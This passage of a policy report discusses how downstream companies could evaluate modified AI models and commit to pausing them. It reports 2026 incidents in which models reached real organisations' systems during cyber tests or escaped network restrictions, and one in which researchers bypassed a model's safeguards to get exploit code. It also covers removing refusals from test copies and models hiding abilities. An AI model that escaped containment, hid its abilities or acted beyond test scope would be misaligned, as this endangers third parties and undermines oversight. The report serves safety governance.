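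| Step | What the company needs | Who can refuse it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Obtain the developer's results and the limits of its safety case | Scores, test methods, the versions tested and the assumptions behind the conclusion | The developer |
| 2. Record what changed | Its own training and tool records, and the exact version of the original | A host or data supplier that keeps such details to itself |
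| 3. Choose the dangers the change could affect | Advice from specialists in each field | Specialists bound by secrecy |
| 4. Test the original and modified models | Both models, with and without safeguards, and a set of tasks | The developer, the host or the owner of the tasks |
| 5. Compare the scores | The result of every attempt, including refusals | An outside evaluator that shares only totals |
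| 6. Decide | A limit chosen before the test | Nobody |
| 7. Report to the developer and the authority | A contact at each, and permission to share the results | Anyone whose confidentiality terms cover the tests |

### Obtaining the developer's results and their limits

A low score from the developer is of little use to B unless B knows what the developer assumed when interpreting it. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) identifies three assumptions behind the claim that an existing model is safe because it failed a test. The first is that the evaluators considered every relevant way the model could cause harm. The second is that any model capable of the dangerous activity could also do the test tasks that stand in for it. The third is that the evaluators brought out the model's full ability, or at least as much as an attacker could.

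B's changes can undermine any of these assumptions. If the developer concluded that its model couldn't carry out a long attack on a network because it failed at planning, that failure no longer prevents the attack once B's software does the planning. OpenAI's gpt-oss failed its hacking tests mostly because of weaknesses like this, which a customer's software might correct.

Barnett and Thiergart want developers to publish and justify their assumptions, and outside experts to review them. They think developers may be able to justify the assumption that tests show a model's full ability when the danger is misuse, because evaluators can have better access to the model than the public does. They see no current way to justify it for a model that might act on its own and hide what it can do. B is left with the same uncertainty as the developer, however well it runs its own tests.

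The Code requires a developer to record almost exactly the information B needs. In a report on each model, the developer must explain why the risks are acceptable and list the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. But the report goes to the EU's AI Office, and the developer has to publish only a summary, and only where that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. The Code's introduction encourages agreements to share information with companies that modify models, but doesn't require developers to sign them.

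The AI Act itself gives B somewhat more. Williams and colleagues note that Article 53 requires providers of general-purpose models to make information and documentation available to certain users, chiefly companies that build the model into their own AI systems. That duty covers what a customer needs to know to use the model properly, which is much less than the full results of a biological weapons test.

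A developer has good reasons to keep those results private. Detailed tasks could help an attacker, and tasks that leak online can end up in the training data of later models, which makes the test worthless. The list of conditions reveals much less. A rule requiring developers to give modifiers that list, in confidence if necessary, would help companies like B without exposing the tests.

### Recording the change and choosing what to test

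B should record the exact version of the original model, the data and compute it added, the tools it connected, any filters it removed, and how long the model may now work on a task. The Code lists further training, extra tools and more computing power at the time of use as changes that can undermine a developer's earlier conclusion, so they make a reasonable checklist.

B then has to decide which dangers to test for. The Code requires every signatory to consider four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control over the model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation of people. If B's own training used only computer code, testing all four in depth would waste effort, because that training would probably affect the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks and perhaps how well it works without supervision.

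Training on code, however, can also weaken a model's refusals about biology. B should therefore run a short test of refusals in every field and save the full evaluation for the fields its data or tools plausibly affect. If a short test gives a surprising result, that field needs the full evaluation too. The Code divides testing similarly for developers, who run lighter tests at set points and do a fuller assessment when the results warrant one.

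### Testing both models with the same effort

B should test the original model too, rather than compare its own score with the one the developer published, because a difference in test setup can easily be as large as the effect B is trying to measure. Cursor and Moonshot measured the same model, Kimi K2.5, on the same programming benchmark and got scores almost eight points apart.

Both models should therefore attempt the same tasks, with the same tools, time limits and number of attempts. The prompts can differ, because a model that B has trained to expect one format may do badly with another, but equal work should go into getting the best from each model. This is close to the elicitation budget that Barnes proposed. If B's engineers spend three months learning to prompt the new model and an afternoon on the old one, the comparison will partly measure their practice with the new model.

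At a minimum, the Code also requires evaluators doing that work to match the skill of the attackers they are worried about and to give the model tools like those it will have in use. For Company C, which built an agent without training anything, the "modified model" is the whole agent. C should compare that agent with the same model in a simple, competent scaffold.

The hardest thing to obtain is a version of the model that doesn't refuse harmful requests. In *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) call this a "helpful-only" model and argue that evaluators need to test it as well as the safeguarded one. Tests of the helpful-only model show what an attacker could do after defeating the safeguards. Tests of the released model show how well the safeguards work, but on their own they give only a lower limit on the potential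 harm, because nobody can try every method of getting round a refusal.

When Bowen and colleagues surveyed the field in early 2025, few outsiders had access to models without safeguards. Independent evaluators, including the UK's government institute, mostly tested safeguarded versions through an interface. A developer's own description of its tests can also be misleading. Meta said it ran some of its cyber tests "without guardrails", but the models still refused requests.

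A company in B's position can get around the problem in several ways. It can ask the developer to run the tasks on a helpful-only version and return the results. It can hire an outside evaluator to whom the developer already gives access. If it holds the weights, it can train the refusals out of a test copy itself, provided its licence allows this and it can keep the copy secure. A company with only an interface account usually can't train out the refusals, and the developer may suspend the account when it sees a series of dangerous requests.

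The Code comes close to solving this by requiring signatories, after release, to give an adequate number of independent outside evaluators free access to the version with the fewest safeguards. But it defines "independent" as not financially or operationally dependent on the developer, so a company whose product runs on the developer's model would probably not qualify. B's best chance of getting that access is therefore to work with an evaluator that qualifies.

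Without such access, B should at least count refusals separately from failures. Suppose the original model solves 12 of 60 tasks (20 per cent) and refuses 15, while the modified model solves 21 (35 per cent) and refuses none. The original solved 27 per cent of the 45 tasks it attempted, so if the refused tasks were no harder than the rest, nearly half of the 15-point rise comes from lost refusals. B would need to restore the safeguards in either case, but only the rest of the rise suggests that its training added ability.

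### Comparing the scores

Now suppose that neither model refused anything and the scores were again 12 of 60 for the original model and 21 of 60 for the modified one. A rise of 15 percentage points would be alarming if real, but 60 tasks are too few to be sure that it is. The standard error of the difference is √(0.20 × 0.80/60 + 0.35 × 0.65/60), or about 0.080. Multiplying by 1.96 gives a margin of about 16 points, so the 95 per cent interval runs from about −1 to 31 points.

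The result is consistent with anything from the modification having no effect to it more than doubling the success rate. With 240 tasks for each model and the same success rates, the standard error would halve and the interval would narrow to about 7 to 23 points. B could then conclude that the model had improved on these tasks, but not exactly by how much.

B could have foreseen this before it spent any money. If the true rise is from 20 to 35 per cent, a test with 60 tasks per model has slightly less than a 50 per cent chance of detecting it. The chance rises to 80 per cent with about 135 tasks per model and to about 96 per cent with 240. Samwald and colleagues list sample size and statistical power (the chance of detecting a real effect) among the ways to show that an evaluation is sound.

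Both models attempt the same tasks, but these figures treat the two runs as independent, as if each model had faced its own random selection. B can sometimes get a narrower interval by pairing the results task by task. If the modified model solved all 12 tasks that the original solved and another 9, pairing gives an interval of roughly 6 to 24 points, even with only 60 tasks. If it instead solved 15 new tasks but failed 6 that the original had solved, pairing hardly narrows the interval. B should therefore keep the result for every task as well as the totals.

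The 240 tasks must also be different from one another. Running the same 60 tasks four times reduces the effect of luck in each attempt, but it can't show how the model would do on other tasks.

A more serious problem is that a company hoping for a reassuring result has a reason to run a small test. With few enough tasks, almost any increase will fall within the margin of error, and the company can report "no significant change". A regulator should instead ask for evidence that the increase is smaller than an agreed limit. Suppose the limit is 10 points and both models score 20 per cent. With 60 tasks each, the interval for the difference runs from −14 to 14 points, so the company hasn't shown that its model is within the limit. With 240 tasks each, the interval runs from −7 to 7, which is enough to show that it is.

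B also needs to compare the modified model's score with the developer's danger threshold. If that threshold is 40 per cent, the score itself matters more than the increase over the original model. A score of 35 per cent on 60 tasks has an interval of 23 to 47 per cent. Even with 240 tasks, the interval of 29 to 41 per cent just includes the threshold. B would need more tasks or a wider safety margin before it could claim that the model is below the threshold.

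### Deciding and reporting

B should write down its limits before it sees the scores, or it will be tempted to choose limits that its model meets. It should also decide in advance what to do if a result is unclear. The safest rule is to run more tasks and treat the model as having failed until they are done.

Bowen and colleagues would base release decisions on test results with and without safeguards. If the unrestricted model has no dangerous ability, a company may be able to release it even when its refusals are weak, though it should strengthen them before the next, more capable model. If the model has a dangerous ability but refuses reliably, the company may offer it through a restricted interface. It should not hand out the weights, and it needs very reliable safeguards before it lets customers fine-tune the model. If the model has a dangerous ability and its refusals are weak, they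 would allow no release without stronger protections. B's pause commitment then determines what it must stop doing and for how long.

The developer needs to hear about the result too. If B's training uncovered an ability that the developer had missed, other customers with the same base model may find it. The Code obliges developers to tell modifiers how to report serious incidents, and to update their own assessments when they have good reason to think those are wrong. But B might compete with the developer and be reluctant to reveal what it has built. B could tell the developer which danger it found and in which version, and give the full details only to the authority.

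In the EU, the Code requires B to give the AI Office its own model report by the time it places the model on the market. If the AI Office believes B is acting in good faith, B can submit the full report up to 15 business days later, with an interim version in the meantime. The report must include at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, so that officials can judge whether the model failed or refused. California's law does not cover B, so B does not have to report its results to any authority there.

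### What a company can reuse from an earlier evaluation

The Code allows a provider to rely partly on an earlier evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than one already assessed. Samwald and colleagues call the earlier model a safe reference model and set conditions that both models must meet.

The reference model must either have passed the full assessment, with a report sent to the AI Office, or have been on the market before the Code appeared in July 2025. The company must also know enough about the reference model. The Code assumes this if the company developed the model, or if it has the weights and all the other information needed for the full assessment. There must also be no other good reason to think that the reference model's risks are unacceptable.

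The new model must then meet three conditions:

- The company foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question.
- On up-to-date, lightweight benchmarks, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, apart from a negligible margin of error or small gains that don't materially add to the risk.
- No known difference in design, abilities, tools or safeguards would be likely to raise the risk materially.

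If the company lacks information about any of this or its measurements are imprecise, it has to allow a wider safety margin.

A company applies these conditions to each danger separately. B's model solved more cyber tasks than the original, so B could hardly claim that its model was similarly safe in that area. B might still make that claim for biological weapons if the model's biology scores hadn't risen and it still refused harmful requests as reliably as the original. Modifiers usually want to improve a model at one kind of task, so judging each danger separately makes the rule more useful to them.

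A company whose model qualifies must still run its own evaluation. For each danger where the model qualifies, however, the company needn't hire outside evaluators or give independent researchers free access after release. If the model qualifies for every danger, the company also needn't publish a summary of its report. Under a separate rule, providers needn't repeat parts of "the model's previous systemic risk assessments" that are still appropriate, but it isn't clear whether B could count the original developer's assessment as a previous assessment of B's model.

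The condition about information will exclude many modifiers. Someone who downloads open weights seldom has the training data or the full test results, and a company with an interface account has neither these nor the weights. The developer can therefore decide whether a customer may use the shortcut by sharing or withholding its records. The exception for older models is generous, because a model that was on sale in early July 2025 can serve as a safe reference even if nobody tested it properly, as long as there is no other reason to think it unsafe. If a reference model later loses that status, every company that relied on it has six months to find another or do the work it had skipped.

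### What it costs, and how few can do it

Companies rarely publish what a dangerous-capability evaluation costs, so any estimate has to add up the separate costs. Computing is the easier one to estimate. If B runs 240 tasks on two models, each with and without safeguards, and allows five attempts at each task, it will run 4,800 attempts. At an assumed $10 each, they would cost $48,000. ARC Prize's bills for testing GPT-6 Astra suggest that $10 may well be too low for agents that work for hours.

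Staff are likely to cost more. The Code suggests at least 20 business days for most dangers and evaluation methods. At 20 days per danger, a team of three would spend 60 person-days on one danger and 240 on all four of the Code's dangers, about a year of one person's time. The staff would also need unusual skills. The Code's examples of suitable qualifications include a relevant doctorate or three years of work in the field.

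METR's *Safety Security Framework* (2025) is a free template that any company may copy, with example wording on test standards, staffing and the "similarly safe" rule. METR cautions that the template doesn't necessarily reflect what it considers a good framework. The Code lets small and medium-sized companies give less detail in their reports and ask the AI Office for help arranging outside evaluations.

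Money doesn't solve the shortage of evaluators. In a statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the chairs who drafted the Code's safety chapter said they had assumed that only about 5 to 15 providers would have to follow it. If extending the duty to downstream companies added another 30, the number needing evaluators would be three to seven times as large. Under the Code, a company that searches early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, and finds nobody qualified may already go ahead without an outside evaluation, but it must count the missing evidence as added uncertainty.

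The market for testing cyber-offence is also concentrated. One firm, Irregular, has tested models for OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google. ComplexDiscovery's *Recent AI evaluation incidents expose gaps in containment configuration and evidence* reports that Irregular raised $80 million in September 2025 at a valuation of $450 million, which suggests that investors expect demand to grow. A company that modifies a model and wants an experienced evaluator may find that the best candidates already work for the model's developer.

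### The company, an outside evaluator or a government institute

| | The company itself | An outside evaluator | A government institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the modification | The most complete | Whatever the company hands over | Whatever the company hands over |
| Access to a version without refusals | Only with the developer's help, or by altering its own copy of the weights | Possible if the developer agrees | Possible if the developer agrees |
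| Interest in the result | Wants to release the model | Wants to be hired again | No sale at stake, but may rely on labs' cooperation |
| Main weakness | Often lacks the skill | Scarce | Can take on few models, and need not accept a given one |

A company that tests its own model can start at once and repeat the test whenever it changes something, which suits a product that changes as often as Cursor's. But the company also has the strongest reason of any tester to stop looking once the result is reassuring.

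Outside evaluators can compare models from many companies and will have seen more ways a test can go wrong. Their independence is less certain, since the company being tested usually pays them. Under the Code, an evaluator must have no financial dependence on the provider it tests, which a firm with only a few large clients might find hard to show. Government institutes avoid this problem and can use classified information about weapons, which a private company can't obtain. However, they could never test every modified model, and they have no obligation to test B's.

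The most workable arrangement is to divide the tests by how dangerous they are to run. B can check refusals and run screening questions itself, on ordinary computers. Tests in which a model attacks live systems, or works on the details of a pathogen, should go to an outside evaluator with secure facilities. A public institute could take the tests that need secret information, along with a sample of the rest to check the private results. This division also matters because tests of dangerous abilities can do damage themselves.

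### The 2026 incidents in tests run by Irregular

In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their models had entered the systems of real organisations during cybersecurity tests run by Irregular. The models were supposed to attack fictional targets on networks cut off from the internet, but a setup error had left the networks connected.

| Developer | Disclosure | What its models entered | The developer's explanation |
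|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 30 July | Working systems at three organisations | A misunderstanding between it and its evaluation partner |
| OpenAI | 4 August | One organisation's website | A misconfigured test environment |
| Meta | 5 August | An outside company's online service | A misconfiguration by Irregular |
| Google | By 19 September | Systems at three companies | The model took them for part of the test |

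Anthropic found its cases by reviewing 141,006 test runs, according to *Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026). The company said it saw no sign that the models had pursued goals of their own or deliberately tried to escape. Irregular said that Meta's case came from the same fault as Anthropic's and involved no escape from a sealed environment. In the separate, better-known attack on Hugging Face in July, OpenAI's models did break out of an isolated test.

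Google's test took place in May. ETV Bharat's *Google Confirms Gemini AI Hacked Three Companies During Cybersecurity Test* (2026) reports that Irregular told the affected labs in late July, but Google confirmed the case only in September, after The Wall Street Journal had reported it. Google said that Gemini had stopped on its own each time, and that the company hadn't needed to announce the case because its safety measures had worked. Sabin (2026) notes in *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap* that Google had until then been one of the few AI labs not to disclose a security lapse.

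The companies addressed responsibility only in public statements. Meta blamed Irregular outright in a statement quoted in Business Standard's *Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing*, while Anthropic's wording divided the fault between itself and Irregular. In *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, Martin (2026) reported on 7 August that Irregular would not say whether other clients were affected, and he described questions of legal liability and disclosure as unanswered. Irregular had told the labs by then, but the public did not learn that Google was among them for another six weeks.

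Eastern Eye's *How did Google’s Gemini end up hacking three real companies?* quotes Heather Adkins, Google's vice president of security engineering, as saying that the three companies had been informed and that Irregular had changed its testing processes. Irregular said it had fixed all the problems it knew of and promised a paper on how to contain models safely during cyber tests. Meta promised a full account once its investigation was complete.

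### Does more testing mean more danger?

These incidents give opponents of a downstream duty a good argument. In a cyber evaluation, testers instruct a capable model, often with its refusals removed, to attack a target. Four of the world's richest AI developers, working with a specialist firm, couldn't keep such tests away from real companies. A duty on companies that modify models would lead less experienced companies to run more of these tests.

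The more organisations run live attack tests, the more likely it is that at least one will leave a test connected to the internet by mistake. If each organisation has a 2 per cent chance of doing so in any year, the chance that at least one does is about 26 per cent with 15 organisations and about 87 per cent with 100. These figures are only illustrative, because the 2 per cent is invented and the calculation treats the mistakes as unrelated.

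When a few firms run most of the tests, one fault can affect many labs. In the Irregular case, a single fault affected all four. But one firm could also trace the fault, warn its clients and repair it for everyone, whereas a hundred companies, each with its own fault, might never have noticed. ComplexDiscovery reports that models also acted outside their permitted scope in government tests at the UK's AI Security Institute, though the institute said that the attempts failed, caused no harm and never left the test environment.

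The objection has less force against testing as a whole. The models already had the ability to break into these systems before anyone tested them, and customers connect similar agents to the internet every day. Without tests, a company would learn about that ability from an attack. Most evaluation work, such as questions about laboratory procedure, checks of refusals and exercises on recorded data, can't break into anyone's network because it involves no live targets. The answers may still need to be kept secret.

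The incidents are a reason to restrict who runs the most hazardous tests, but not to exempt modifiers from evaluation. Before each live test, someone other than the person who built the environment should confirm that it is isolated, and the evaluator should watch the runs as they happen. The contract should state who checks the environment, who can stop the test and who pays for damage, because Anthropic and Irregular evidently had different understandings of what each had set up.

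Evaluators should also have to report incidents themselves. Under the Code, a developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days, counted from when it learns that its model was involved. Google's test was in May, but Irregular's warning came in late July. A modifier that hires an outside evaluator would be in the same position. The deadline should therefore run from when the evaluator discovers the breach, and the evaluator should notify the affected organisation as well as the client and the authority.

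## Making a pause commitment work for a company that depends on another's model

Suppose Company B's evaluation finds that its modified model has crossed a danger threshold. B can stop only its own work, and its rivals can go on building with the base model, which is still on the market. A lab that gets such a result before release can keep the model from everyone outside the lab.

When a company builds on another developer's model, how much its pause achieves depends on where the dangerous ability came from. If it came from laboratory data that only the company holds, withdrawing the company's model makes the ability unavailable. If the company used a published method and public data, another of the developer's customers can repeat the work, so the pause removes only one supplier. The company may then do more good by warning the developer, which can tighten its controls for every customer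 it can still reach.

### What a downstream company can stop

| What the company stops | How it does so | What continues |
|---|---|---|
| Further training | Ends the run and locks away the latest checkpoint | Sales of earlier versions |
| Release of a modified version | Holds the version back, or switches it off on its servers | Any copies that customers run themselves |
| The agent's access to tools | Withdraws passwords, network access and permission to run code | Ordinary questions and answers |
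| Its own internal use | Closes the staff accounts and automated jobs that call the model | Customers' use, unless the company stops that too |

The obvious first step for Company C is to cut off its agent's tools. Without a command line or network access, the agent can't attack a network itself, though it can still explain how to. Cutting off tools does little if the model's answers would help someone make a biological weapon. In that case, the company has to withdraw the version or block those answers.

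Internal use is easy to overlook. A company that withdraws a model from customers may want to keep it for its own engineers, perhaps with more tools and fewer filters than customers had. That may be acceptable if the worry is misuse by strangers, but not if the worry is that the model will act outside its instructions.

### When the company's own test crosses the threshold

The company should stop the risky activity before it investigates the result. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks*, OpenAI expects staff on its own training and test runs to pause an activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a critical security boundary is false. OpenAI's monitoring increases the computing power needed to run the models it covers by an estimated 20 per cent. A small company can't keep specialists on call all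 night, but its software could automatically cut off an agent's access to tools if nobody clears an alert in time.

B has to notify the developer, any cloud host that must help switch the version off, and the authority where the law requires it. Customers need to know which functions will stop and what will replace them, but not how to reproduce the danger. Resellers of B's product have to pass the notice on.

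If a company runs the model on its own servers, it can send requests to another model within minutes. If customers run their own copies, the company can only rely on its contract with them, so it makes sense for it to promise not to give customers the weights until the evaluation is finished.

When B withdraws a version of its model, its customers can fall back on an earlier version, the unmodified base model or another developer's model. The previous version may be almost as dangerous, particularly if B updates its product several times a day, so B should return to the last version that passed its evaluation. The other two options also have to pass, with B's tools attached.

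Some work should stop. The research firm Gartner advises companies to choose a fallback for each piece of work according to its risk, and to pause any work where a change in safety behaviour would be unacceptable. For example, a laboratory supplier that uses an agent to screen for suspicious orders shouldn't switch to a model that nobody has tested for that task.

### The suspension of Claude Fable 5

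A downstream company's finding can also lead to a much wider withdrawal. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. They share an underlying model, but Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for cyber defence. Researchers at Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service, got past Fable 5's safeguards and prompted it to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one.

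Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the US government acted after it learned of Amazon's report. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the order reached the company at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. The National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had issued the order, and calls it the first known use of US export controls against a particular frontier model.

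The order barred foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, from accessing either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone. NDTV's *90 Minutes To Shutdown* reports that the company said it had about 90 minutes to comply.

The withdrawal spread quickly through the companies that supplied the models:

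- Amazon's cloud business, AWS, said that Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for all users in all regions, according to Reuters' *Anthropic Has Asked Us To Revoke Access To Claude Fable 5*.
- GitHub (2026) suspended Fable 5 the same day throughout Copilot, its programming assistant, and kept the other Claude models running.
- APIYI (2026), which resells access to models, paused its supply because Anthropic and AWS had paused theirs. It posted the notice about five hours after the order reached Anthropic.

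The US government allowed Anthropic to restore Mythos 5 to selected organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, 18 days after the order. Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic restored its own products first and promised to reconnect the cloud hosts as quickly as possible. AWS customers seem to have had a short wait, since Classmethod's *Testing the Resumed "Claude Fable 5" on Amazon Bedrock* (2026) confirmed the model was working there on 1 July.

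### How dependent companies coped

Most companies coped with the suspension by moving to another Claude model. Cosmic's *Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back* describes how the company, which runs agents for its customers, automatically moved every agent using Fable 5 to Claude Opus 4.8. Cosmic claims that its agents ran without interruption. After the suspension, they stayed on Opus 4.8 unless customers switched them back. This is a sensible default because it gives customers time to test the returning model.

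Other companies had no equal substitute. Kilo, which makes coding tools, had offered Fable 5 to all its users from the first day, and its *You Don't Have to Use Fable and Mythos* says the model was especially popular for reviewing code. In Business Standard's *US govt's curbs on Anthropic models reignite calls for sovereign AI*, an Indian cybersecurity executive said that companies designing automated security tests around the models had to return to older tools. He expected repairs to take weeks instead of hours. His firm works in that field, and the companies he described were still designing their systems, so his estimate is more a forecast than a measured loss.

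The overall damage was probably small because Fable 5 had been available for only three days. Forrester's *Total Recall* says most enterprises had not yet meaningfully built it into existing products. The case is good evidence of how fast a withdrawal can reach companies that use a model through an interface. It is much weaker evidence of what would happen to a company that has spent a year building on a model, or if a withdrawal removed a developer's whole family of models.

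The suspension also gives a reason to test the fallback model for the danger that caused the pause. Anthropic found that Opus 4.8 could identify the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had identified in Amazon's report and produce the same demonstration of an attack. So customers who moved to Opus 4.8 still had the ability that had prompted the order. Anthropic used this result to argue that the order was unjustified, and it had an interest in that conclusion. But if the result is right, the suspension did little to reduce that danger. It might have done more against a method that unlocked the stronger abilities of the underlying model.

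Fable 5 returned with a new filter that Anthropic had trained. The filter blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases, but it also stopped more harmless programming requests. Anthropic sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8, so a company using Fable 5 may get some of its answers from Opus 4.8 and should test its product with both models.

Anthropic said that applying the government's standard everywhere would essentially halt new releases, because every model has some weakness of this kind. It supported a legal power to block unsafe models, provided the process was transparent and based on technical facts. Anthropic has begun drafting a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to rate how serious a bypass is. The scale covers how much ability the bypass adds beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easily someone could turn it into an attack,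 and how easy it is to find. A downstream company could use such a scale to decide whether a finding calls for a new filter or a full withdrawal.

### Copies the developer can't switch off

Anthropic needed AWS to act even though Fable 5 ran only on servers belonging to Anthropic and its hosts. A licensed copy on a customer's own machines would keep working until the customer turned it off, so the licence has to specify when the customer must do that and how to prove it.

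Open weights leave the developer with even less power. If Moonshot withdrew Kimi K2.5, Cursor could keep running Composer 2, its modified version, as long as it had the weights. Moonshot could only end any commercial arrangement and refuse to supply later models.

A developer that withdraws a model should say whether the reason also applies to models built on it. If the base model has a dangerous ability, most modified versions probably have it too. If the fault is in a filter on the developer's servers, companies that host their own copies need to check only their own filters.

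Anthropic already attaches conditions to some models wherever customers get them. According to AWS (2026), Fable 5.1 is a "Covered Model", which means extra rules on data retention, safety review and access apply on every host. Anthropic could add a duty to stop when it gives notice, and this would also apply to companies that have no direct contract with Anthropic, such as customers of a cloud host.

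A government order can apply to these companies without any such term. The National Law Review warns that companies may have to prevent foreign nationals from using a restricted model through internal tools and automated agents, as well as by direct login. It advises them to look for model names and automatic fallback settings hidden in their software. Otherwise, a product set to use "the latest model" could start calling a restricted one without anyone at the company choosing it.

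### OpenAI's September 2026 pause

OpenAI's pause in September appears to have affected its own research rather than its customers. On 20 September an agent in training found a gap in OpenAI's network restrictions and reached a public chatbot. It should have had only an offline copy of the web. OpenAI stopped the run and then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, as quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*.

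OpenAI probably meant "inference with tool-use" to cover only its internal use, though the phrase, read literally, could include customers' agents. IANS reports no loss of service, and a shutdown of every agent built on OpenAI's best models would have been news. Fortune (2026) reported in August that work on customer-facing products continued during the company's earlier pause. Clearer wording would have let customers know whether this pause covered their agents.

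OpenAI said it had assumed in its safety case that the model couldn't reach the live internet, and that the incident exposed a gap in its controls. No test score had crossed a threshold. A downstream company's commitment likewise needs to require a pause when an assumption behind its safety case fails, even if its last evaluation looked reassuring. A customer that relies on a similar network filter would also need to hear about the gap, even though it had no part in the training run.

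*OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026) reports that OpenAI would resume training only when confident that it had additional safeguards, and that it expected to pause again. Customers can plan around pauses like these more easily than around the withdrawal of a model, because a pause in training delays the next model but leaves their current products running.

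### Whether such promises last

Anthropic's policy change in February 2026 shows how competition can undo a commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) presented version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy as an update that kept what had worked. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company dropped its pause commitment. The company also turned some protections, including a demanding security standard, into recommendations for the whole industry. It did not lower the protections it already had in place.

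Anthropic argued that some promises make sense only if other companies match them. If a careful company stops alone, less careful ones may overtake it, leaving it with less influence over how the technology develops. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer.

The new policy replaced the pledge with published risk reports and a list of non-binding safety goals. Anthropic also promised to match competitors' protections where they are more effective and cost about the same. GovAI's first reaction was rather negative. Other critics said that Anthropic's employees had described the old policy as binding, so outsiders had trusted a promise that the company later removed. A recommendation to the whole industry can't replace that promise, because companies can ignore a recommendation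 without breaking any commitment. Later versions of the policy have kept the separate section of industry recommendations, including Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July.

Events since then give Anthropic's argument mixed support. *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some training in August, while Anthropic said it didn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its latest report. By early September, both had paused some training. Fortune (2026) described them as competing to look attentive to safety without slowing so much that they lost customers.

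So a company can pause alone, at least briefly and for part of its work. But these pauses followed embarrassing incidents, so they are weak evidence of whether a company would stop for months because of a test result that only it had seen. eWeek's *OpenAI Slows AI Development After Hugging Face Breach* quotes Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the safety organisation Apollo Research, as saying that slowing down voluntarily "worsens your positioning in the race".

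A downstream company may face stronger commercial pressure than a lab, because its rivals can use the same base model and its customers may be able to switch to one of them in an afternoon. But Anthropic's safety argument is weaker here, since the world doesn't lose a careful frontier developer when the maker of a code editor loses some sales. The company's pause can also be much narrower, since it can remove one tool and keep selling everything else. A downstream company therefore has less reason than a lab to make its promise depend on what competitors do.

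### Switching to another base model

The bigger weakness is that a downstream company can often keep its promise and continue the dangerous work with a different model. If Company C promises to stop using one developer's model when its agent crosses a threshold, it can connect the agent to another model and carry on.

Switching is harder for B because its improvements are in the weights. It would have to repeat its training on a new base model. According to the newsletter datadeepdives, Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, tests whether a company owns its AI by asking whether it could replace the model without losing the expertise it has built up. He advises companies to make replacement easy, which protects them well against a sudden withdrawal but also makes a promise tied to one model easier to escape.

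A pause commitment that covered only Kimi K2.5 would not apply to the other models Cursor could use. According to IDC (2026), Cursor will keep access to Claude after losing OpenAI's models, and OpenAI's decision gives Cursor's new owner, SpaceX, more reason to improve its own model, Grok. Cursor is also training a much larger model from scratch, with ten times more total compute, according to datadeepdives.

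Open models are another alternative, though Epoch AI estimates that they trail the best closed models by about four months in general ability. The gap in a field such as biology could be shorter or longer. If the gap is also four months for the dangerous ability in question, a company that gives up a closed model could find a comparable open one about four months later, and so could its rivals. That is long enough to build safeguards or warn potential victims, but a pause by one company can't keep the ability away from everyone for much longer.

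A company's backup model may also become unavailable at the same time as its main one. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that while Fable 5 was unavailable, the US government asked OpenAI to limit its newest model, GPT-5.6, to vetted partners. A company that had planned to switch to the best rival model might have been unable to use that one either.

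The promise should therefore cover what the company's product can do, whichever model it runs on. Company C could promise not to offer an agent that can break into a protected network unless specified safeguards are in place. Changing the base model would then trigger a new evaluation instead of ending the pause. TechTarget's *Anthropic models' foreign national ban exposes AI dependency risks* advises businesses to keep a second model ready for quick replacement. That second model needs a current evaluation too. This extra testing is worthwhile for an agent that could do serious damage, because a company whose product has just stopped working is unlikely to wait weeks for a test.

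### What the 2026 calls to slow down ask of downstream companies

Calls to slow AI development have mostly concerned the labs. Fortune reports that the summer's incidents prompted an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", and Condon notes that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic have both called for a slowdown. In his September essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed outside evaluators embedded in AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. None of these steps specifically involves stopping work at companies that build on someone else's model.

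If the labs slow down, modifiers could keep improving the models already available, as Cursor did when it made two products from one Kimi checkpoint. Companies that build on closed models could still add better tools. An agreement on the pace of progress that counted only new base models would miss both. The largest modifiers should therefore be part of any such agreement, while a company that connects a chatbot to its customer records has little to contribute.

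### Clauses for a workable commitment

A downstream company could make a useful promise with the following clauses:

1. The promise covers the company's products and internal use, whichever base model they run on. It applies to affiliates and to contractors working on the company's behalf.
2. The company stops if an evaluation crosses a limit set in advance, if an assumption behind its safety case fails, or if the developer gives notice of a danger that affects its version. An unclear result counts as a failure until more tests settle it.
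3. A named person can order the stop without asking the sales team. If nobody can show within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, the software cuts off the agent's tools.
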